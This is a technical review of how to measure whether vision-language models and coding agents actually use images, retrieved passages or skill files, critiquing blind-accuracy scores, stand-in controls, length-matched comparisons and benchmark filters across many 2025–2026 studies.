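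A replacement can fail as a test by removing too little information, as well as by disturbing too much. On a set of yes-or-no questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.7 percent normally and 85.8 percent with the image tokens replaced. A model could hardly do so well without information from the images, so the replacement must have left most of the useful information in place. The small drop for images therefore does not show that the models hardly used them. The cluster averages may preserve enough of the information, or the network may already have passed it on to other tokens. An exploratory test fits the second explanation. Replacing the tokens at the output of the image encoder, the part that first processes the picture, lowered the score by 22 points, while replacing them at a later layer lowered it by only 2.

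### One model, three stand-ins

*You Prefer This One, I Prefer Yours* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can use words such as "mine" and "yours". Each image shows a boy and a girl at a table with some objects. The model plays one of them and picks the right message from four, such as "I prefer yours" or "You prefer mine", so random guessing would score 0.25. The researchers also ran the test with no image, an empty image and an unrelated image.

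| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.633 | 0.266 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.391 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.484 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.211 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| Ovis2-8B | 0.484 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ovis2-4B | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.312 |

With the right image, GPT-4o scored 0.826, 0.721 and 0.672 under three reworded prompts. Compared with the highest of these, its score was 0.12 lower with no image, 0.19 lower with an empty image and 0.56 lower with an unrelated image. These differences are approximate because the prompt wording also varied between conditions. The true differences are unlikely to be much larger, since none of the seven models scored above 0.88 with the right image and the main prompt.

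GPT-4o did so well without an image because the main prompt names the speaker, the person looking at the object and the object's owner, which is all the information the answer requires. If the prompt had left out the owner, a model could have worked out whether to say "I" or "you" but would have had to guess between "mine" and "yours", and would have been correct about half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.703, which suggests that the runs without an image used the main prompt.

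GPT-4o's score fell almost to chance when it received an unrelated image, even though the text presumably still gave the answer. Most of the 0.56 gap therefore seems to come from the harm done by the wrong image rather than the loss of the right one. Dong and colleagues take the lower scores as confirmation that visual information contributes to performance. For GPT-4o, the score without any image is better evidence of how much the correct image helps.

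The ranking of the stand-ins also varies between models. Llama-4-Scout did best with the unrelated image, whereas Ovis2-8B got nearly half the items right with no image and none right with an empty or unrelated one. Guessing among four options would not produce a score of zero, so Ovis2-8B must have refused, answered in the wrong form or kept picking wrong options. Finding out which would require reading its responses. The scores are consistent with 128 trials per condition, which would give each score a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4o's 7-point difference between no image and an empty one could therefore be chance, but its drop with the unrelated image is too large for that.

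Different replacements sometimes produce similar results. *VisionQ* (2026) tested models as judges that compare the outputs of computer-vision methods. Every judge's accuracy fell to between 26.9 and 33.0 percent, near chance, whether the images were blank or came from another question. Only two judges declined to answer any questions, and they declined at most 8.7 percent, so refusals do not explain the fall. Because blank images and wrong images have different faults, a result that holds with both is unlikely to come from either fault.

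A stand-in may also make a model stricter or more lenient across the board. Suppose a judge sees an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones. With a blank image, it rejects 95 percent of the wrong answers and 90 percent of the right ones. Someone who counted only the errors it caught would conclude that it does better without the image. A measure from signal detection theory avoids this mistake:

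$$d' = z(\text{rejection rate for wrong answers}) - z(\text{rejection rate for right answers}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Here $d'$ falls from 1.68 to 0.36, because with the blank image the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports this measure for a real comparison. It was lower with a blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

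Adding an image can change a model's answers regardless of what the image shows. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen models judged whether expressions in sentences were literal or figurative. An image that matched the sentence should have confirmed the label a model had already given, but it changed as many labels as an image that contradicted the sentence. Both kinds of image illustrated the expression, so the study does not show how an unrelated image would affect the labels.

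### A negative gap with complete dependence

What replaces the resource can even reverse the sign of the gap. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) asked a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B questions about well-known facts. The model received three retrieved passages, no passages, or three true but off-topic passages, with 147 runs per condition.

| Passages | Instruction | Correct | Declined to answer |
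|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Answer only from the context | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Irrelevant | Answer only from the context | 0% | 100% |

When the without-arm has no passages, the gap is −6.1 points, and retrieval seems to have done slight harm. Giving the without-arm irrelevant passages while keeping the with-arm the same changes the gap to +77.6 points, and the model then seems to have depended on retrieval for every correct answer.

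Both descriptions can be true, because the instruction to answer only from the context shuts out what the model already knows. Let $r$ be the share of questions whose passages contain the answer, $a$ the share of those that the model then answers correctly, and $k$ the share it can answer from memory. If the model obeys the instruction completely,

$$\text{gap} = ra - k.$$

Suppose the passages contain the answers to 80 of 100 questions, the model reads them perfectly, and it could have answered 85 from memory. It then gets 80 right with the passages, all by using them, and 85 right without them, so the gap is −5 points. The gap is negative whenever the model's memory covers more questions than the search does, and it doesn't show how closely the model follows the passages.

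Fasolino's model answered eight questions correctly without passages but failed to answer them correctly with retrieval. In all eight cases, the search had missed the answer. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and replied "Not enough information" with them. The task did not require the passages, but the model depended on them because the prompt forbade it to use anything else.

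Fasolino acknowledges that the prompts differ between arms. An instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense without a context, so the arm without passages had a different instruction. The six-point loss could come from the passages, the change of instruction, or both. One solution is to tell the model in every arm to use any passages that help and its own knowledge otherwise. That wording will not always restore the lost answers, since a similar instruction hardly helped in Pandey's pilot.

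The study is also small. Each arm has 147 runs, three for each of 49 question slots, and the slots contain 37 distinct questions. The difference between 83.7 and 77.6 percent is nine runs, the equivalent of three slots. Fasolino argues that the direction does not depend on the exact margin, but a difference of this size is too small to establish which arm is better. Chance cannot explain the score of zero with irrelevant passages, but that result comes from one small, compressed model and one strictly worded prompt. Other models may follow such an instruction less closely.

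A further control gave both arms byte-identical prompts, so any differences came from randomness in the model's output. The model answered 115 of 147 correctly in one arm and 114 in the other. Only one run changed from right to wrong, although the wording of the answers differed in 11.6 percent of the pairs.

This control exists because an earlier version of the study had a faulty baseline. The study mainly measured the effect of falsifying retrieved passages. With three passages and a share $p$ to falsify, it set the number of falsified passages to $\max(1, \lfloor 3p \rfloor)$, which is never zero, so the supposedly untouched arm contained one falsified passage. That arm scored 102 correct against 115 for the truly clean arm, with 14 losses and 1 gain. Fasolino attributed the difference to random output and strict scoring until a reviewer pointed out that it was too lopsided for that. Comparing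 the prompts would have exposed the error immediately.

### Matched controls for added text

Even irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's accuracy. So when the resource is a long document or a file of instructions, removing it without putting other text in its place mixes the effect of its content with the effect of prompt length.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, separated the two for agent skills in web development. They took 31 public skills and 50 programming projects, each a chain of 20 tasks that build on one another, and picked out 117 pairs in which the skill suited the project. Four models worked under these conditions, with three runs of each combination:

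- no skill;
- the suitable, or *target*, skill;
- an irrelevant skill within 5 percent of the target skill's length;
- the target skill with one part removed, for a small subset of pairs.

A skill often comes with scripts and reference files, which would make its length hard to match. Yang and Fan put only the main instruction file in the prompt and left the other files in the agent's workspace. The first three conditions then divide the total effect of a skill into two parts:

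$$\underbrace{P_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{P_{\text{irrelevant}} - P_{\text{none}}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{P_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{irrelevant}}}_{\text{content}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks that the agent passed within two attempts. The results, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
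| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

On average, the skills slightly harmed every model. Yang and Fan conclude that the longer prompt distracted Sonnet and Qwen, while the content of the skills misled GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The first two models would therefore need shorter skills, and the other two would need skills with better content.

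The evidence is better for the first half of this conclusion. The length effects for Sonnet and Qwen have 95 percent intervals that exclude zero. The content effects for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are only about one point each, and GPT-5.1's total effect could be zero. Yang and Fan also report that Sonnet's average score varied by up to 4.4 points between repeated runs of the same condition, about as much as the largest total effect. Three repetitions remove only part of this noise.

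The equation holds whatever the control contains, but whether its two parts measure the effects of length and content depends on the control. An irrelevant skill adds instructions for a different kind of work as well as length. If an agent tries to follow them, the "length effect" includes the harm from bad advice, and the content effect looks more favourable than it would against harmless filler. Qwen's +1.2 could partly reflect this. Filler is also an imperfect control, because a page of random words is unlike anything an agent normally receives. Using both controls would show how much the split between length and content depends on which one is chosen.

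Individual cases show the effect of a skill's content more clearly than the averages do. In one project, Sonnet passed no tasks without a skill because it built an empty page element, which the test treated as invisible. With the target skill, which included the information that elements need text and a visibility setting, the pass rate rose to 18 percent. With the irrelevant skill, the pass rate was zero again, so the improvement came from the target skill's content.

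In another project, the skill's content did harm. Sonnet gave a heading and a button the same label, "Create Blog", and the test could not distinguish them. Without a skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With the skill, which recommended labels that describe the action, it chose "Create Blog Post". That label still contained the heading's words, so the agent failed the test. This failure ended the chain of tasks in that run, so a single button label can account for much of the average on projects like these.

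The fourth condition has no length control. Yang and Fan removed the rules, the warnings or the example code from skills that had helped, and compared each shortened version with the full skill. Removing the examples shortened the input by about 34,000 tokens per run. Sonnet did 15.3 points better without the examples. The shorter prompt could be the reason, since extra length seemed to hurt two models, Sonnet and Qwen. But Qwen did 3.7 points worse without the examples, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

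### SkillsBench and its missing control

Skills look far better in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the larger study whose runs Zhang and Long reanalysed. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. On 87 tasks, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 percent without skills to 50.5 percent with skills that people had selected for each task. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

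Differences between the studies could explain the opposite results. Many SkillsBench tasks need specialised procedures, such as analysing seismic data or detecting network intrusions, that a model is less likely to know than ordinary web programming. SkillsBench agents saw a short description of each skill and could choose whether to open it, whereas Yang and Fan put the full instructions in every prompt. SkillsBench reviewers also rejected proposed tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without the skill, so the benchmark's average gain is a poor estimate of a skill's effect on a typical task.

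SkillsBench has no matched control, so it cannot show how much of the 16.6-point gain came from the procedures in the skills. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of it could come simply from "more context", and they call for comparisons with irrelevant text of equal length. SkillsBench still supports the conclusion that supplying these skills raised success on these tasks. That is what a developer deciding whether to install them needs to know, because the extra length comes with the skills.

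Other results suggest that length doesn't explain most of the gain. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but the most exhaustive ones raised it by only 0.7. If extra text helped by itself, the longest skills should have helped most, though this comparison is imperfect because the skills of different lengths belonged to different tasks. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills, while selected skills raised the same agents' scores by at least 18.2 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because some agents never found the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

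With a length control, the content effect could also turn out larger than the total effect. If irrelevant skills lowered the SkillsBench pass rate by 3 points, the content effect would be 19.6 points instead of 16.6. Irrelevant skills lowered scores in the web-development study, though with different tasks and models. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generation, where the resource is reasoning that the model writes before it draws. According to one of its automatic judges, filler text lowered the average rating by 0.07 while the model's own reasoning raised it by 0.30, so the extra words alone cannot explain the improvement.

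### Unequal settings

A matched control is of little use if the arms differ in some other setting. For example, many current models have an adjustable level of reasoning effort, which determines how much reasoning they write before answering. If one arm has a document and high effort, and the other has no document and medium effort, the gap between them combines the two effects. Separating the effects requires running one of the missing combinations as well.

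Such differences are easy to overlook when a provider chooses the default. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models that grade work against a list of criteria, and sorted their runs into medium-effort and high-effort conditions. It treated the main runs of two judges, Luna and Gemini, as medium effort, relying on a separate calibration for support. Luna also ran at a temperature of 1, the only setting it allowed, while the other language-model judges ran at zero. These differences are between judges, but the same defaults could also distort a comparison between a with-arm and a without-arm. *It's Not What the Image Shows* avoids the problem by switching off every judge's reasoning mode.

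Even at the same effort level, a model may write twice as much reasoning when it has a document to discuss, and the extra reasoning may improve its answer. For a developer, that improvement is a real benefit of the document, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model took the answer from the document needs to rule out the extra reasoning as the cause. Recording the length of the reasoning in both arms would help.

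The date of the runs can also matter, since a provider may update a commercial model without changing its name. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) ran all four of its arms on one day. In these arms, a judge looked for errors in sentences when given the source article, a reference text, both or neither. It scored 0.552 with the reference alone and 0.565 with neither, so the reference alone did not help. Two more runs with the reference alone scored 0.555 and 0.551, which suggests that the result is stable, although the arm with neither text was not repeated.

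Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, list what to hold fixed when testing agents with and without skills, including the model version, sampling settings, tools and their versions, task order, and limits on output, time and total tokens. The prompt is the same in every arm and never names a skill. Each run in the main comparison starts without memory of earlier ones, because an agent that remembers a successful attempt may no longer need the skill. The researchers repeat or flag runs interrupted by a network fault or similar failure instead of counting them against the agent. Otherwise, an arm with longer prompts could score lower just because its requests time out more often.

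The protocol had no results as of November 2026, and it does not include a length-matched control. It sets the same token limit with and without the skill, so the agent with the skill has fewer tokens left for the task after reading it. A separate allowance for reading would remove that disadvantage but give that agent more tokens in total. The equal limit suits a developer with a fixed budget, while the separate allowance is better for measuring what the skill's content contributes.

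## Questions that can be answered without the resource

A radiologist who reads that a patient has a fever, a cough and chest pain may suspect pneumonia before she opens the X-ray, but she still opens it, and it may change her mind. Vision-language models can often answer from the text too. If a model gets 60 percent of a test's questions right without images, its *blind accuracy* is 60 percent, so text, memory and luck must be enough for many of the questions. This doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them, because blind accuracy is measured without any.

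### Four models on six benchmarks

Asadi measured blind accuracy, meaning accuracy without the images or videos, for four leading models of late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the six benchmarks cover medicine and biology: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and two sets of questions about videos. Asadi kept the prompts word for word when removing the images and videos, so a prompt might still include an instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

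The study divides each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with images and calls the result the *mirage score*. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images, on average across the benchmarks. Average scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones towards the top.

The mirage score, which is a model's score without images divided by its score with them, does not correct for random guessing. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75 percent with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67 percent. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8 percent without images and 61.5 percent with them, for a mirage score of 71 percent. Subtracting the 20 percent expected from random guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 57 percent, which is still high.

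Asadi also reports that blind accuracy was always larger than the extra accuracy that the images added. The study's counts don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1 percent) and scored 68.8 percent with them, so the images added 36.7 percentage points. The two figures may come from different runs.

The arms also differed in reasoning effort for OpenAI's model, which ran at high effort with images and medium effort without them because high effort sometimes sent it into endless loops. The researchers compared the two levels on some of the datasets and found no significant difference. If medium effort did reduce the model's accuracy, its reported blind accuracy is too low, and the true mirage score is higher than the reported one.

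To test how well a model could answer from text alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that cannot take images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the benchmark's questions and answers. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of reading X-rays, but it doesn't show how the other models reached their answers, since they may never have learned those patterns.

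Asadi writes, "We do not claim that models never use images," but concludes that one often can't tell from a high score whether a model understood the images or inferred the answers without them.

### Guessing and assuming an image

In the main comparison, the blind prompts gave no hint that anything was missing. Asadi calls this *mirage-mode*, because the models tend to answer as if they could see an image. In *guess-mode*, the researchers told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give its reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess-mode on all three benchmarks tested. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, mirage-mode did better in 23, guess-mode in 5, and 2 were tied. If the prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

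The researchers suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes that an image exists, and on more obvious clues when it is told to guess. That may be right, but the extra sentences also asked for a written reason, which could itself affect the score. A third prompt that asked for a reason without mentioning the missing image would help to separate the two explanations. People who build benchmarks often use a guessing prompt to find questions that don't need the image, and either way they will miss some.

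Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The main comparison used prompts that named these benchmarks, so its mirage scores for them include any gain from the names.

Models very often assume that an image is present. Asadi asked a range of models 200 questions about nonexistent images, with no further instructions, and on average they confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) tested 14 models, and they answered confidently without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 percent of cases.

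A model may answer without the resource even when it is allowed to say it doesn't know. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) added "unknown" to the possible answers. When there was no image, six of the seven models tested chose it so rarely that the rate rounds to zero. Yet two of those six chose it about 80 percent of the time when heavy noise covered the image.

### A filter for answerable questions

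Asadi's remedy is a filter called B-Clean. It runs every model on the benchmark without images and drops each question that any model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The researchers applied it to three models and three benchmarks, and it kept 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

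| Benchmark | Model | Without images, all questions | With images, all questions | With images, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
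| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but some of those questions do need the image. Suppose a question has five options and nothing in the text helps. If three models guess independently, the probability that at least one of them is right is

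$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 0.488,$$

so the filter would throw away about 49 percent of a benchmark in which every question depended on its image. With yes-or-no questions it would throw away 88 percent. More candidate models make this worse, and ten independent guessers would remove 89 percent of the five-option questions.

Lucky guesses don't explain all the questions the filter removed. If it kept 51 percent of MicroVQA's image-dependent questions, and these were the 23 percent of all questions that it kept, then image-dependent questions made up about 45 percent of the benchmark. At least one model could answer the other 55 percent from text or memory. That share would be larger if the models tend to make the same guesses, because luck would then remove fewer questions.

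The filter also discards many questions on which the images helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, 185 more than without them. Only 37 of its correct answers were to questions that the filter kept. The other 148 of its net gain of 185, or four fifths, came from questions that GPT-5.1 missed without the image but one of the Gemini models got right.

GPT-5.1's score of 15.4 percent on the kept questions is lower than the 20 percent expected from random guessing. With only 240 questions, chance could just about produce the shortfall, but the filter can produce it too. Every model's blind answer to every kept question was wrong, because the filter dropped the rest. A model that repeats its blind answer when it has the image is therefore wrong again. If $r$ is the share of kept questions on which it repeats itself, and $c$ is its accuracy on the others, then

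$$\text{filtered score} = (1 - r)\,c.$$

A model that repeats 40 percent of its wrong answers and picks at random among the other four options for the rest scores 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percent. On the full benchmark, the same behavior could produce an ordinary score, because some of the repeated answers would be right.

Errors in the answer key also make the kept questions look harder. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong with or without the image, so the question tends to be kept. If 5 percent of MicroVQA's answers were wrong and all of those questions were kept, they would make up more than a fifth of the kept set.

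GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks after filtering. Asadi interprets this as a sign that answering without images had inflated the original rankings. But the two models differ by only 2.0 and 1.1 points on the remaining questions, with standard errors of about 3 points, so chance could easily have reversed their order. Asadi advises using the filtered scores only to compare models used in the filtering. Even in those comparisons, if one model gives unusual answers without images, the filtering removes questions that could have favoured its rivals.

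### The same answer in both arms

Comparing the answers themselves might seem to give more direct evidence, since a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may have ignored the image. *Mirage Probes* uses this comparison to label responses given with the image. A response is "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions, and must exceed 0.7. A response is "non-mirage-like" if the model expresses uncertainty or says that it can't answer when it has no image. The study sets most other cases aside as ambiguous.

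These labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a model reads every image perfectly, but would have answered 45 percent of the questions correctly from the text alone. It gives the same answers to those questions with and without the images, so the label could count all of those images as ignored, which is another case of the redundancy problem. Conversely, a model that says an image is missing may just be cautious, and might not use an image when it gets one. *Mirage Probes* describes the label as a proxy.

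The study tested how well the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, predict the labels. It used pairs of rewordings of the same question about the same image, where one wording had led to a mirage-like response and the other had not. A simple classifier given the network's main internal state chose the right label 57 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the response was right 45 to 67 percent of the time. On a larger set without such matching, the word classifier did better than the activation classifier on every benchmark, so much of the difference between the groups in that set lies in wording.

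The most accurate classifiers, at 71 to 97 percent on the matched pairs, used the difference between the activations with the image and without it. But the labels also depend on how the responses differ between those two conditions. This gives the classifiers an advantage in predicting the labels, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they detected an ignored image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It includes blank and wrong images in the test, uses automatic judges to assess the response itself, and checks those judges against human labels.

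A model's answers with and without the resource can also match by chance. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, note that two random answers to a yes-or-no question agree half the time. They blurred each image at seven increasing strengths and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every strength. Random yes-or-no answers would pass this test with probability $(1/2)^7$, or less than 1 percent. At the strongest blur, where even the outlines of objects had disappeared, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave its original answer to 49.2 percent of questions, averaged over the benchmarks, but only 32.2 percent of its answers had stayed the same throughout.

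On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, about half of the answers stayed the same through every step. Of these, 93.3 percent were right, while accuracy on all the questions fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that don't change with visual detail. The 93.3 percent is less surprising than it looks, because the unchanged answers are ones the model gave for the sharp images, and 92.7 percent of all its answers for those images were right.

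An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model ignored the sharp image. Suppose a model reads sharp images perfectly and says "no" whenever it can't make out the object. Every correct "no" would then stay the same through all seven steps. If half of the right answers are "no", half of the model's answers would stay the same, much as in the experiment, even though the model had relied on the image throughout.

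An answer can also stay the same while the model's confidence in it falls. Lan and colleagues blacked out the pixels of objects in pictures, then asked whether those objects were present. On POPE, the yes-or-no benchmark that RePOPE corrects, the seven models still answered "yes" to 67 to 94 percent of the questions, compared with 93 to 99 percent for the intact pictures. But $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ fell, so removing the pixels had an effect even where the answer did not change. The surrounding scene and the outline of the blacked-out area may have kept the answer at "yes". With no image, every model performed near chance.

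### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

A much-quotable figure of this kind comes from Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*: on up to 97 percent of a benchmark's questions, blurring the relevant part of the image left a model's output almost unchanged. For each question, a program picked out the main noun phrase, such as "spoon", and a detector looked for that object in the image. Zhang then blurred that region and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

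$$\text{VSI}(x, q) = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

VSI stands for Visual Sensitivity Index. Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ is the blurred version, $q$ is the question and $f$ gives the model's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. Zhang counts the model as insensitive on a question if its index is below 0.05. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.78 is just small enough to count as insensitive.

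Across the 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks, the share of questions on which a model was insensitive ranged from 40 to 97 percent. According to the paper's summary, the assumption that a model uses its visual input fails on these questions. The paper's own control supports a narrower claim, that Qwen3-VL-8B nearly always responded to the image but often did not respond to the loss of one detail. In a sample of 200 questions, the model was insensitive on 41.5 percent when Zhang blurred the relevant region, but on only 6 percent when the whole image was blurred.

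Some of that insensitivity is reasonable. A model may still infer a spoon from the rest of a kitchen scene, or recognise the blurred spoon. Many POPE questions are about objects that aren't in the picture, yet the detector found a region to blur for more than 97 percent of POPE questions. Blurring a region that doesn't contain the object shouldn't change a correct "no". The insensitive share was usually highest on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams. The detector failed on about 19 percent of HallusionBench questions, and Zhang considers blurring one region less informative for such images.

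Zhang also tested whether the models registered the blur internally. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier using the output of each model's image encoder could tell blurred images from sharp ones 72 to 79 percent of the time. The models' most likely next token changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the same questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language part of the model doesn't pass it on. However, the classifier shows only that the blur is detectable, and a model can detect blur without having any reason to change its answer.

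Insensitive answers are also mostly right in at least some cases. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5 percent on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive, and made no errors on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another benchmark, MMVP, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, at 15 percent compared with 25 percent for the most sensitive fifth. A low index may therefore be a useful warning on some tests, but this needs to be checked for each one.

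### A benchmark with low blind accuracy

Blind accuracy is low on some benchmarks, which makes the gap much easier to interpret. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 522 image and video tasks that people find easy, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion written for the task. People passed 93.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, passed 53.6 percent with the images and videos and 6.6 percent without them.

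GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times without the image or video. It passed 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the passes to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The counts fit that explanation. If the model had guessed on about 77 such tasks, on average it would have passed about 67 at least once and about 10 all three times. It passed only 4 all three times, so there is little sign of a stable group of tasks that it could solve from the text. The wording of at least one question did hint at the answer, though. The question mentioned rescue workers clearing a "muddy channel", which suggests a flood or mudslide. The model gave that answer and invented uprooted trees and torn-away banks as evidence.

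The gap is 47 points, and most of it must come from the images and videos. It is probably somewhat too large, because the blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Asadi's comparison showed that this kind of prompt can lower blind accuracy, and a model that had to answer would have guessed more of the answers correctly by chance.

Singla and colleagues also found low blind accuracy on questions from existing datasets. Six open models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. The models had to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list, so guessing was much less likely to succeed. But the largest model had only about 11 billion parameters, and a larger one might answer more of the questions correctly without the image.

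### Contamination and ceilings

Blind accuracy can also be high because of *contamination*, which means that the training data included test questions and their answers. This is a serious possibility for public benchmarks, especially those built from public material. VQA-RAD, for example, takes its images from a free online database of medical cases. The increase in accuracy when a prompt names the benchmark is a hint of contamination, though a model could also have learned a benchmark's style without memorising its answers.

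A model that has memorised an answer gets the question right with or without the image, so contamination shrinks the gap between the two scores even if the model reads images as well as before. Suppose a model scores 80 percent with images and 20 percent without them. Half of the questions then leak into the next model's training data, and it memorises the answers. The next model scores 90 percent with images and 60 percent without, so the gap halves from 60 points to 30.

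A *ceiling effect* is the more general form of this problem. When blind accuracy is $b$, the gap can't be larger than $1 - b$, so a model that scores 95 percent without images can gain at most 5 points from them. Dividing the gap by the room that was left corrects for this:

$$\text{share of available gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

In the example, this is 60/80 before the leak and 30/40 after it, or 75 percent both times. The correction is exact only if the leaked questions are typical of the rest. It also becomes very unstable as blind accuracy approaches 100 percent. At 95 percent, one extra point in the gap changes the result by 20 percentage points.

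### What choosing questions can repair

A filter like B-Clean would drop far fewer questions because of lucky guesses if it ran each model three times, shuffled the options each time, and dropped a question only if a model got it right every time. A random guesser with five options would do that with probability 0.008, so three such models would remove 2.4 percent of image-dependent questions instead of 49 percent. Without shuffling, a model that always prefers the second option would repeat its lucky guess. Filtering with different models from those in the final comparison would also help, since a candidate's answers without the image would no longer be wrong by design.

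Filtering out questions that models can answer without the resource becomes less effective over time. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve when it was built, but GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9 percent of the remaining questions correctly without images. The models used for filtering were presumably weaker than GPT-5.1, and the benchmark has since been available to anyone collecting training data.

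Writing new questions is an alternative. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions for 540 images in several ways. The questions it wrote from the image alone, without the original question, were the hardest for all 11 models tested. They were also the least reliable, and human reviewers corrected 42.8 percent of Gemini's answers to them. Guo and colleagues used human writers and three rounds of review, and kept only 522 of 3,466 tasks.

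Selecting questions this way makes a large gap more likely, so the gap is a poor estimate of how much images help on ordinary questions. It also leaves out the important case where the text itself suggests an answer. For example, a hospital's X-rays come with a patient's age, symptoms and history, which often suggest a diagnosis. A test that includes only questions with uninformative text can show that a model can read an X-ray, but not whether it does so when the notes already point to an answer.

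## Whether training taught the model to use the resource

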